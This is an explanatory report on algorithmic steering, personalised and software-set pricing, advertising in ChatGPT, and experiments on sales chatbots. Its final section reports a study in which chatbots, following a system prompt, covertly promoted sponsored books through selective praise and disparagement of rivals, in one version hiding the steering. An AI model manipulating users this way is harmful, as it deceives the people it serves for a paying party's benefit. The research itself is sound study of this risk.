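The result depends on Maya not understanding what the platform knows. In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues describe what could happen if she did. She could treat any offer other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation and refuse it, which would leave the platform unable to use its knowledge. This would protect her when gloss lasts, but she would also lose the helpful recommendations when gloss fades quickly. The economists show only that this is one possible equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy.

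Heidhues and colleagues find that rational buyers fare better. With many products and accurate steering, such a buyer knows that her impression of the recommended product is inflated, and by roughly how much. She subtracts that amount and estimates the product's value better than she would have without steering. Few shoppers could make this correction, and the researchers take the heavy use of such steering as a sign that many do not.

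Policies that inform users may still leave them far from rational. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) finds that when recommendations become easier for everyone to check, a platform that can commit to a recommendation policy in advance may make more false ones. Easier checking turns some wavering customers into people who will check regardless of what the platform does, so the platform gains less by earning their trust and more by exploiting those who still don't check. This can happen when the population includes both sophisticated and naive customers. If the platform cannot commit to a policy, easier checking never increases false recommendations.

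Explaining the ranking algorithm has mixed effects on shoppers too. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that decides which of two products a shopper sees first and earns more from one of them. If she doesn't understand how it decides, the platform does best by always showing the profitable product first. If she does understand, she can also learn something from its choice about which product suits her. She gains from this if she was moderately optimistic about the profitable product, but loses if she was pessimistic about it and has no time to look further.

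### If users can leave, or the platform wants them back

Competition disciplines a platform only if customers notice that it is treating them badly. While B's gloss lasts, Maya is pleased with her course and has no reason to look elsewhere. A rival could win her with a lower price, which would reduce her loss, but she still would not learn the language. A rival that told her B was a poor course would have to persuade her to doubt her own experience.

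Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that new platforms might help if they can credibly commit to using data differently. But in *A model of behavioral manipulation*, their summary for the Brookings Institution, they say it is unclear whether competing platforms would manipulate less. In the Fuqua School of Business's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi says competition could make the problem worse, because every platform a user joins could exploit the same data.

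*Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) models platforms that show people something they did not ask for, such as an advertisement, before what they came for. More diversion earns more from each visit but attracts fewer visits. Two platforms divert people less than a monopoly does if they are close substitutes, but may divert people more if they are moderately different, because visitors are then harder to win and each platform tries to earn more from those it has. Visitors in this model know how much each platform diverts them before they choose one, so the result for close substitutes gives little reassurance about Maya's case.

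A platform that fears losing customers avoids products that visibly disappoint them, but these are not always the worst products. The platform in the main model already takes future sales into account, but bad news about one course does not damage Maya's trust in the next. Suppose instead that she abandons the platform after the first course that fails her. If gloss fades at once, the risk of losing her protects her, and the advantage of offering A first grows from €1.78 to €12.79. If gloss lasts, the advantage of offering B grows from €0.90 to €9.26, because A might fail and drive her away, whereas B will not. If gloss wore off after a year or two, the risk of losing her could still deter a platform from offering B, provided it valued her custom for longer than that.

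There is evidence that repeat custom restrains at least one company. Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia (2023), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a uniform bestseller list with personalised rankings. Shoppers searched and bought more. The researchers inferred that the algorithm gave some weight to profit but estimated that shoppers still benefited overall. They argue that retailers may generally favour such rankings to keep their customers. However, such estimates usually infer what people value from what they choose, so they may overstate the benefit of glossy products, which people choose and overvalue.

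### Data that could test the model

A good test would give a platform's recommendation system access to personal data for a random half of its users. Researchers would compare what each half was offered and what users thought of their purchases after a week and after a year. They could identify glossy products by high early ratings and few early returns, followed by cancellations and regret. An independent assessment of quality would be an even better measure, since some users may never notice that they bought something poor.

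If the model is right, personal data should shift recommendations towards glossy products in markets where buyers take a long time to regret a purchase, and away from them where regret comes within days. This reversal is the model's most distinctive prediction, because a shift towards poor products in every market could mean that their sellers pay higher commissions. The model would be hard to defend if personal data improved purchases even where faults take years to appear, or if users with data-driven recommendations did equally well in both kinds of market.

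Large retailers and app stores probably hold much of the data such a test needs, because they run randomised trials and record purchases, returns and ratings. Outside researchers have only parts of it. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that new empirical work was much needed to document and quantify this kind of manipulation.

The slides *Discussion “Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare”* describe research, presented by the economist Alessandro Acquisti, that covered 493 participants and 2,370 products. Products in targeted advertisements cost on average 25% more than those in search results, and their sellers were more likely to have the lowest rating. Participants did better with the advertised products than with random ones, but worse than with those they could find by searching. These results fit both a platform that promotes products because they look better than they are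 and one that sells space to whoever pays most. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know which products the platform expected people to overrate, and how long it expected the mistake to last.

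## Prices set from personal data

In the model of Maya and her language courses, the platform always charges the highest price she will accept. Real sellers don't know that price, but data about their customers can help them estimate it. Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Critics call it surveillance pricing. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, businesses, pricing experts and the current chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, have criticised that term.

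### How software turns data into a price

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to describe the pricing tools they supply to other businesses. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (FTC, 2025) presents the staff's first findings, based on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics.

A shop that uses such tools usually starts with its own records of what a customer has bought. Its website can add her approximate location, her device and language settings, how far she scrolls, where she moves her mouse and what she leaves in her basket. The shop can also import information from loyalty schemes, booking systems and data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal data. The software then typically works in four steps:

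1. It links these records to one person, for example through her email address or a cookie, a small file that a website stores in her browser.
2. It infers things she has not stated. If she sorts products from cheapest to most expensive, she may be short of money. If she chooses fast delivery for infant formula, she may be a hurried parent who cares less about the price.
3. It assigns her to a group, such as loyal customers or customers who may drift away, and predicts how likely she is to buy.
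4. It recommends a price, a discount or an order in which to show her the products.

Companies can personalise what people pay by offering discounts selectively, without changing the price on the label. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a pharmacy sends discount codes for over-the-counter medicines to occasional buyers but not to regular customers, who would probably buy anyway. The regular customers then pay more than the others, and they can't see this from the shelf price. The same software can also steer a new parent towards more expensive baby thermometers without changing any prices.

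### Personal prices, changing prices and random tests

Two other practices also produce prices that differ or change, and people often confuse them with personalised pricing.

| Practice | What the price depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised pricing | Data about the buyer | A shop sends a coupon only to people who it thinks would otherwise not buy |
| Dynamic pricing | Demand, supply or the time | Taxi fares rise for everyone when a concert ends |
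| Random price test | Chance | Half of a shop's customers see eggs at $4 and half at $4.50 |

Companies can combine these practices. A taxi app could raise all its fares in the rain and raise them further for riders who rarely compare prices. A random price test treats customers alike on average, but it shows the company how strongly people react to a higher price. If the company records who reacted, it can use the results to personalise prices later.

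A shopper who learns that her neighbour paid less cannot tell which pricing practice caused the difference. Researchers can find out by comparing the prices that many shoppers are offered at the same moment, which rules out changes in demand, and then checking whether any price differences vary with the shoppers' traits.

### Why buyers can gain or lose

Suppose a product costs a seller €4 to supply. Clara would pay up to €10 for it and David up to €6. If the seller must charge both the same price, it charges €10 and makes a €6 profit from Clara, since selling to both at €6 would make only €4. If it can charge each a personal price, it also sells to David.

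Suppose Clara would pay up to €10 for a product and David would pay up to €8. With a single price, the seller does best to charge €8 and sell to both, so Clara pays €2 less than the product is worth to her. With personal prices, the seller can charge Clara €10, and she loses that €2 benefit.

| What Clara and David would pay | Pricing | Prices | Seller's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
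| €10 and €6 | One price | €10 (David does not buy) | €6 | €0 |
| €10 and €6 | Personal | €10 and €6 | €8 | €0 |
| €10 and €8 | One price | €8 | €8 | €2 |
| €10 and €8 | Personal | €10 and €8 | €10 | €0 |

In the first case, personal prices create €2 of value because they bring in a customer who would not have bought at the single price. In the second, they create no value and transfer €2 from Clara to the seller.

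David gets the product in the first case but pays the full €6 it is worth to him. He gains only if the seller's estimate is imprecise. For example, if a third person, Emma, would pay up to €5.50 and the seller knows only that David and Emma are students, it still charges Clara €10 but earns more by selling to both students at €5.50 than to David alone at €6. David therefore gains €0.50. With more exact data, the seller could charge him €6 again, so buyers may benefit from crude student discounts but lose when sellers can predict precisely what each person would pay.

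Personal prices do not necessarily favour the poor. People may be willing to pay a lot because they are rich, but also because they are in a hurry or have an emergency.

These examples involve a single seller. If another shop with the same costs knew that Clara would pay €10, it could offer her the product for €9. The first shop could then offer €8, and the price could fall towards €4. This competition protects Clara only if she compares offers and the shops set their prices independently.

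### What the FTC's study established

The six suppliers had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing shops, department stores and online casinos. Several suppliers advertised that their clients' revenue grew by 2–5% and their margins, the gap between price and cost, by 1–4%. These are the suppliers' own claims, and margins can rise through lower costs as well as higher prices. Still, the claims show that suppliers market the tools as a way to earn more from the same customers.

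The study is much weaker evidence of how often companies charge individuals different prices. The staff did not measure prices, and some of the 250 clients may have used the tools only to set one price for a whole store. Some suppliers objected that their products were not designed to set individual prices. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), by the law firm BCLP, points out that the staff discussed only hypothetical uses. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went beyond her staff's evidence when she said in the agency's press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices.

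In October 2026 the FTC began a second inquiry, this time into companies that deal with the public. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. They must document the data and procedures they use to set prices and, where they employ gig workers, pay. Each has 45 days from receiving its order, so the answers should arrive around mid-December. The inquiry does not accuse any of them of breaking the law. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agency wants to know whether a ticket, ride or delivery costs one person more than another because of personal data. The companies' answers could be much better evidence than the 2025 study, because they know what they charged and why.

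The House Oversight Committee (2026) told the FTC that several companies it had approached own patents for tracking shoppers' behaviour. The patents do not prove that the companies use this technology, because companies often patent methods they never use.

### The test of Instacart's prices

Instacart is a US platform for ordering groceries from local shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software helps retailers experiment with prices. Instacart told retailers that Eversight could raise their sales by 1–3% and that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment.

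Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a test of these prices that the think tank ran with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In each of five sessions in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from the same shop into their Instacart baskets at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices and bought nothing. Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied complete and correct data.

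About 74% of the products appeared at more than one price, and for those products the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets differed less, by about 7% on average, because a shopper who saw a high price for one product often saw a low price for another.

Shoppers therefore saw different prices at the same moment, so changes in demand could not explain the differences. But the researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and people's age, sex, race, income or previous use of Instacart. This agrees with Instacart's explanation that it assigned shoppers to the tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. With 193 people spread over five sessions, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, and they had no record of the Safeway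 shoppers' previous use of Instacart. Even so, the findings are evidence of random experiments and not of personalised pricing.

Instacart also said that most customers saw the standard price, that only ten retailers took part, and that shops have long tested prices in their physical stores to learn what customers care about. It acknowledged that makers of packaged goods may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount.

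The researchers calculated that the differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of what Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. That figure is the gap between expensive and cheap baskets, so a household would lose the full amount only if it always got the expensive one. If Instacart assigned customers to prices at random for each new test, the higher and lower prices a household got would tend to balance out.

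A smaller finding comes closer to manipulation. Everyone at a Washington Safeway saw the same bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price next to it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Shoppers can judge whether the ketchup is worth $4.99, but they cannot check whether the discount is real. The researchers could not establish why the original prices differed.

By 18 December 2025 the FTC had demanded details of the Eversight software (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart’s AI-led pricing tool*). Instacart ended the tests on 22 December (Associated Press, 2025, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*), and wrote in its announcement, "Customers should never have to second-guess the prices they're seeing." The company had known throughout that shoppers were unaware of the tests, but it stopped them completely only after they threatened its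 reputation and drew an FTC inquiry. This fits the prediction that companies repair the harms that cost them money, but supports it only modestly, because Instacart considered the price differences negligible and could end the tests easily.

### When rivals use the same pricing program

Software can also raise prices without any data about individual buyers. Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar flats. If both charge $1,000 a month, each lets 95 flats and collects $95,000. If both charge $1,100, each lets 90 and collects $99,000. If only one charges $1,000, that landlord lets all 100 flats and collects $100,000, while the other, still charging $1,100, lets 84 and collects $92,400. So each landlord earns more by charging $1,000, whatever the other does, and tenants benefit.

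If two competing landlords use the same pricing program and each gives it confidential figures on rents and empty flats, it can recommend a rent of $1,100 to both and discourage either from charging less. The landlords then earn more than they would by competing, although they never speak to each other.

In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas software company, alleging that its program used private information from competing landlords to align their rents. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the department also alleged that the software had features to limit rent cuts and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

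RealPage agreed in November 2025 to settle the Justice Department's antitrust suit. Under the settlement, RealPage will stop offering software that recommends rents from confidential data shared among landlords, and will stop conducting the surveys that gathered such data, ProPublica reports. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor and agreed to help with the government's case against property managers that had used the software, according to the Justice Department. The terms last seven years, though the law firm Reed Smith notes that they may end after four. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026). By July, the court had also issued a final judgment on LivCor, one of the landlords in the case.

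Because RealPage settled, the government never had to prove in court how much the company's software raised rents. Lawyers disagree about how much the settlement will change. *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), by the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, told landlords that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". Rent changes could help settle the question. If the shared data kept rents high, rents in buildings where landlords use the program without that data should fall relative to rents in similar buildings.

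The case also shows that the number of sellers is a poor measure of competition. A city may have hundreds of landlords, but they compete less if most of them get rent recommendations from the same program. A ban on personalised pricing would not help their tenants, since the program can recommend the same high rent for everyone.

### Disclosure laws and bans

In 2025 New York became the first US state to require a warning about personalised prices. With some exceptions, companies must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice does not show which data the company used, or whether that data raised or lowered the price. A customer whose data raised the price would see the same warning as one whose data lowered it, although only the first has a reason to look elsewhere.

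The FTC proposed fuller disclosure in August 2026. Under the proposal, a company should tell customers that their data affects a price, and on what basis, if they reasonably expect that it does not, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The agency would treat failure to do so as a possible breach of the existing federal law against unfair and deceptive practices. MLex's *US FTC seeking input on enforcement policy on personalized pricing* (2026) reports that the agency acknowledged it has no legal power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances.

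States and cities have gone further. Maryland and Connecticut passed the first state bans on prices set from personal data. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a stronger ban, the One Fair Price Act (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). It would stop companies from setting prices with data traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or current location. Dynamic pricing would remain legal if the company disclosed it. The bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature to become law.

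New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing for groceries in July. It applies to data from cameras and sensors in shops as well as data from websites (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). The state also halted the introduction of new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). These labels let a shop change its prices within moments, but everyone in the aisle sees the same price, so the labels alone make dynamic pricing easier but not personalised pricing.

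On 12 November New York's city council approved its own ban on surveillance pricing, the second by a US city. *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reports that Uber was among the companies that argued against it. Elsewhere such objections have had more effect. The sponsors of a Colorado bill withdrew it in 2025 after strong industry opposition, and California's senators narrowed a general ban to grocery shops before its sponsor postponed it.

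Companies object partly to the term "surveillance pricing", which can make a random test or an ordinary discount sound sinister. The economic argument against a ban is that it could hurt people like David, who can afford the product only at a price below Clara's. Lawmakers have tried to protect such customers with exemptions. New York's bill, for example, would still allow discounts for groups such as pensioners and teachers, and through loyalty schemes.

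The exemption for loyalty schemes could also weaken the ban. A shop could set its normal price at €10 and give David a €4 loyalty discount, and both customers would pay what they would have paid under personalised pricing. To prevent this, regulators would have to distinguish a discount that every member can earn from one that a company calculates for a single person.

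## Advertising in ChatGPT

People who ask a chatbot for help often tell it what they want and can afford, which an online shop has to guess from clicks and mouse movements. The US company OpenAI has sold advertising next to ChatGPT's answers since February 2026. The chatbot has more than a billion weekly users.

### From last resort to $3 billion a year

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once described advertising as a "last resort", according to the marketing news site Storyboard18. In January 2026 he confirmed that ads were coming, citing the cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted more varied revenue before a possible stock market listing.

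Users already had grounds for suspicion. According to PPC Land, another marketing site, reports had emerged in December 2025 that OpenAI's models could favour sponsored content in their replies. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, responded with five principles:

- Advertising should support the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
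- It does not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid advertisements.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience before revenue.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. In May it opened a self-service tool for small businesses to buy advertisements, and on 31 August it announced that advertising revenue had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion. In October it expanded advertising to 26 more countries and said it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

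In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30 November (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue extended to twelve months. That period can be as short as one day, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, so the $2 billion figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary month. That is about 4% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue, which was reportedly about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly grown in two months.

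Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors much larger figures in the spring, forecasting advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030. The 2026 figure looks out of reach. The business would earn about $1.3 billion that year even under the generous assumption that it ran at an annual rate of $1 billion from its first day until the end of August, $2 billion until Cyber Monday and $3 billion throughout December.

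The 2030 projection assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which works out at $36 a year from each. In August the figure was below $1. Showing advertisements in more countries would supply part of the increase, but the rest would have to come from showing each person more advertisements or charging more for them. Advertisers will pay more only if the advertisements work, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI mentions an online shop that earned three times what it spent. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that days before the August announcement, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results.

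### How the system chooses an advertisement

A custom language model coordinates the process, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Put together with OpenAI's own descriptions, it works roughly like this:

1. The model interprets what the user is trying to do, drawing on several turns of the conversation and not just the last message.
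2. The system looks for matching advertisements among those that companies have submitted.
3. The advertisers compete in an auction.
4. The winning advertisement appears outside the answer with a label that marks it as sponsored.

In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. An auction for clicks typically multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a user asks how to train for her first marathon. A shoe brand bids $4 per click, and the system predicts that 1% of such users will click. An insole maker bids $1.50, and the system predicts that 4% will click. The shoe advertisement would earn 4 cents on average each time it appeared, and the insole advertisement would earn 6 cents, so the insole advertisement wins.

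OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the data that the February test used: the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to advertisements. Users can switch off personalisation and delete their advertising data. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

Some information still passes between OpenAI and advertisers. Advertisers can install OpenAI's "Pixel", and code of this kind usually sends back data on what visitors do on the advertiser's website. Even without any transfer of data, a company that advertises only in conversations about divorce can guess what the people who arrive from ChatGPT have been discussing. OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", which would limit this if they work.

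ChatGPT shows advertisements to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Users can avoid them by upgrading to the more expensive Plus or Pro plans. Those on the free plan can also opt out by accepting fewer messages a day. The business and education plans have no advertisements.

During the test, OpenAI excluded users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, and it kept advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. It said it would expand as its safeguards matured, so these exclusions are less firm than the five principles, which OpenAI presented as permanent.

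### What "answer independence" covers

OpenAI's central promise is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always separate and clearly labelled.

Taken literally, this means that if a hotel chain advertises, ChatGPT may not praise its hotels, leave out a cheaper rival, or steer the conversation towards travel so that the chain's advertisement can appear.

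Advertising can also influence ChatGPT's answers more slowly, in a way that is harder to identify. Suppose OpenAI compares two versions of its model, and the one that often ends by offering to compare prices gets more ad clicks. If OpenAI releases that version because of the clicks, advertising has changed the answers everybody gets, even though no advertiser influenced any particular answer. OpenAI's commitment to helpfulness ought to prevent this, but in the data, a user who accepts the offer to compare prices will look like one who has been helped.

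The promise about engagement has a similar gap. It covers time spent, but not how many messages people send or how often they return, both of which create openings for advertisements.

It is also unclear what counts as an answer. OpenAI wrote in January that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the August announcement, mentions finding "more native ways" for businesses to deal with customers inside ChatGPT. If somebody asks an advertisement for a holiday cottage whether the road outside is noisy, a label can show who is paying, but the promise doesn't settle whether the reply must be as impartial as the rest of the conversation. This will matter more if companies can instruct the chatbot to sell.

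### Anthropic's case against separate advertisements

In February 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic pledged to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising and ran a series of Super Bowl commercials ridiculing OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE). Anthropic explained its pledge in *Claude is a space to think*.

A familiar concern is that advertisements will shape what a chatbot tells people. If someone mentions that he is sleeping badly, a chatbot with no advertisers would discuss stress, habits and surroundings. One with advertisers has an incentive to look for something to sell him, and he might not be able to tell which kind he was talking to. Two of OpenAI's rules cover this example, as they forbid advertisers from influencing answers and kept advertisements away from health topics during the test. However, the same conflict can arise outside health, such as when someone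 asks about a slow laptop and the best advice may be to delete some files rather than buy something.

Anthropic then argues that even advertisements that don't influence the answers would do harm, because they reward the company for engagement even though the most useful conversation may be a short one.

The economics partly support this. OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every free user's messages. Before February, an extra message earned nothing unless the user eventually subscribed, but now it may bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI makes this exchange explicit by giving fewer messages to people who opt out of advertisements. But because most campaigns bid for clicks or outcomes, an hour of casual chat may earn less than a two-minute conversation about which dishwasher to buy. ChatGPT's advertising therefore rewards long use less directly than a social media feed does. It more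 strongly rewards conversations that end in a purchase, a danger closer to Anthropic's first argument than to its second.

Anthropic overstates the contrast when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Subscribers who stop returning tend to cancel, so subscriptions reward return visits too. But subscriptions do not reward a company for what its users buy elsewhere.

Anthropic predicts that advertising incentives will grow once a company builds them into revenue targets and product plans, until they blur boundaries that used to be clear. This prediction is easier to test. OpenAI's targeting has expanded since January, when the company described matching advertisements to the current conversation. The February test also used past chats, and by August advertisers could track purchases and use "custom audiences", which are usually lists of people they want to reach.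 The boundaries had not visibly changed by then, and OpenAI still promised, in much the same words, to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and keep conversations private.

### Who can afford to refuse

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Friar defended advertising. She said OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)). This is a serious argument, because a student who cannot afford a subscription may well prefer a good chatbot with advertisements to a poor one without them.

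ChatGPT had a free version for more than three years before it carried any advertisements, so free access does not inherently depend on advertising. OpenAI says the advertisements are meant to pay for higher limits and better models on the free plan. They could do so, but so far they pay for little. OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, many times what its advertisements bring in. If OpenAI's explanation is right, limits on the free plan should loosen as advertising revenue grows. If the limits stay the same while the number of advertisements rises, the money is going elsewhere.

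Another reply to Anthropic is that it gives up little revenue by making its pledge. The company says it earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and Forlini describes its deep inroads among business customers. OpenAI has far more to gain from advertising because of its enormous free audience. Anthropic concedes that its choice involves trade-offs and that other companies might reasonably choose differently. It also leaves open the possibility of changing its mind, promising only to be open about its reasons if it does. These points don't rebut its argument about incentives, but they make the pledge weak evidence of unusual virtue. The pledge fits at least as well with the claim that revenue models shape behaviour, since Anthropic depends less on consumers than OpenAI does.

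Fortune (2026) reports that in January, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google insisted that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app. Google could wait because it earns so much from advertising elsewhere. According to PPC Land (2026), Google and Microsoft were already making billions from advertisements placed with the help of AI.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a free account can see whether advertisements are labelled and kept separate from the answers. It is harder to establish whether they influence the answers, and OpenAI's published evidence helps little. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users seldom dismissed advertisements. In August, it said that its measures of trust and relevance remained strong. It gave no figures with either statement, and steady trust would in any case be poor evidence that advertisements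 do not influence the answers, because users who do not notice a chatbot steering them have no reason to trust it less.

Researchers could test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations by opening many free accounts and opting out of advertisements on a random half. They could then ask every account the same shopping questions and compare how often ChatGPT recommends companies that advertise in each group. They would need many answers because ChatGPT's replies vary. If it recommended a brand in 10% of answers without advertising, detecting a rise to 12% with reasonable reliability would take about 3,800 answers from each group.

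Researchers could run an even cleaner test with the self-service tool. They could take twenty obscure but real products, advertise ten chosen at random, and see whether ChatGPT begins to mention those ten more often. The gradual launch across countries allows a third comparison, between answers in places that have just received advertisements and answers in places that do not yet have them.

All three tests are designed to detect favouritism towards particular advertisers. They would probably miss a slower influence, in which OpenAI chooses models that bring in more clicks overall, because people who see advertisements and people who don't may be using the same model. The long Facebook experiment that withheld advertisements from some users had the same weakness. Outsiders might notice ChatGPT talking about shopping more often, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had wanted that or users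 had asked for it. To find out, they would need internal records of why OpenAI chose one version of the model over another, and whether it ever rejected a more helpful version because it earned less. At Meta, comparable records became public only through leaks and lawsuits.

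## Experiments on chatbots that are told to sell

OpenAI says that advertisements "don't change ChatGPT answers". But a shop or travel site could tell its own chatbot to recommend whatever earns the most. This would take only a few sentences in the system prompt, the text that an operator gives the model before a conversation starts and that users normally never see. Several research teams have written such prompts and measured how they changed the chatbot's advice and people's choices.

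### A bookshop with secret sponsors

The most detailed evidence comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University. Early in 2026 they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles priced between $3 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

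Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

1. Search: an ordinary search page put the sponsored books at the top, without a label.
2. Chat with placement: a chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
3. Chat with persuasion: the display was the same, but the system prompt told the chatbot to persuade people to select sponsored books.
4. Persuasion with labels: the chatbot had the same instruction, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
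5. Hidden persuasion: the prompt told the chatbot to persuade people subtly and to conceal that it was doing so.

The researchers used five models as the chatbot: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

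| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33% | −1 point |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30% | −3 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 38% | −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39% | −5 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38% | −5 points |

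The difference between search and chat with placement could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they sold. Only 22% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did could usually identify which books it had favoured, so the main obstacle to detecting the bias was that most people did not suspect it.

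The transcripts help to explain why. The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books in superlatives and often tied them to the reader's stated tastes. They attached caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. A reader who asked for a spy novel might hear that the sponsored one was a breathless thriller made for her and a rival was "a slower read". The chatbots rarely made outright false claims about sponsored books, so a ban on false advertising would cover little of this behavior.

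Criticizing the alternatives correlated more strongly with people choosing the sponsored option than praise did. This does not show that criticism was more persuasive, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation and may have used some of them mostly on people who were already easy to persuade.

Concealing the chatbot's steering reduced sponsored choices at the imaginary shop by about a third, but people still chose sponsored books much more often than with neutral descriptions. It also reduced the share of people who noticed any bias from 22% to 15%. A company worried about its reputation might accept fewer sponsored sales in return for a lower risk of being noticed, so market discipline could encourage companies to hide their steering instead of reducing it.

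### Did the buyers lose anything?

Participants in the persuasion groups kept their books at least as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as genuine conviction, since people pushed into a choice they didn't want should have readily taken the dollar. The finding could mean that the steering did little harm, or that it worked so well that people wanted what the chatbot had promoted.

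The experiment's design limited the possible harm to readers. The sponsored book was chosen at random from the five that best matched the reader's request, so on average it suited her about as well as the other four. Nobody paid for the book either. In a real shop, the seller who pays most for promotion may have the highest profit margin, or a product that would sell badly without help.

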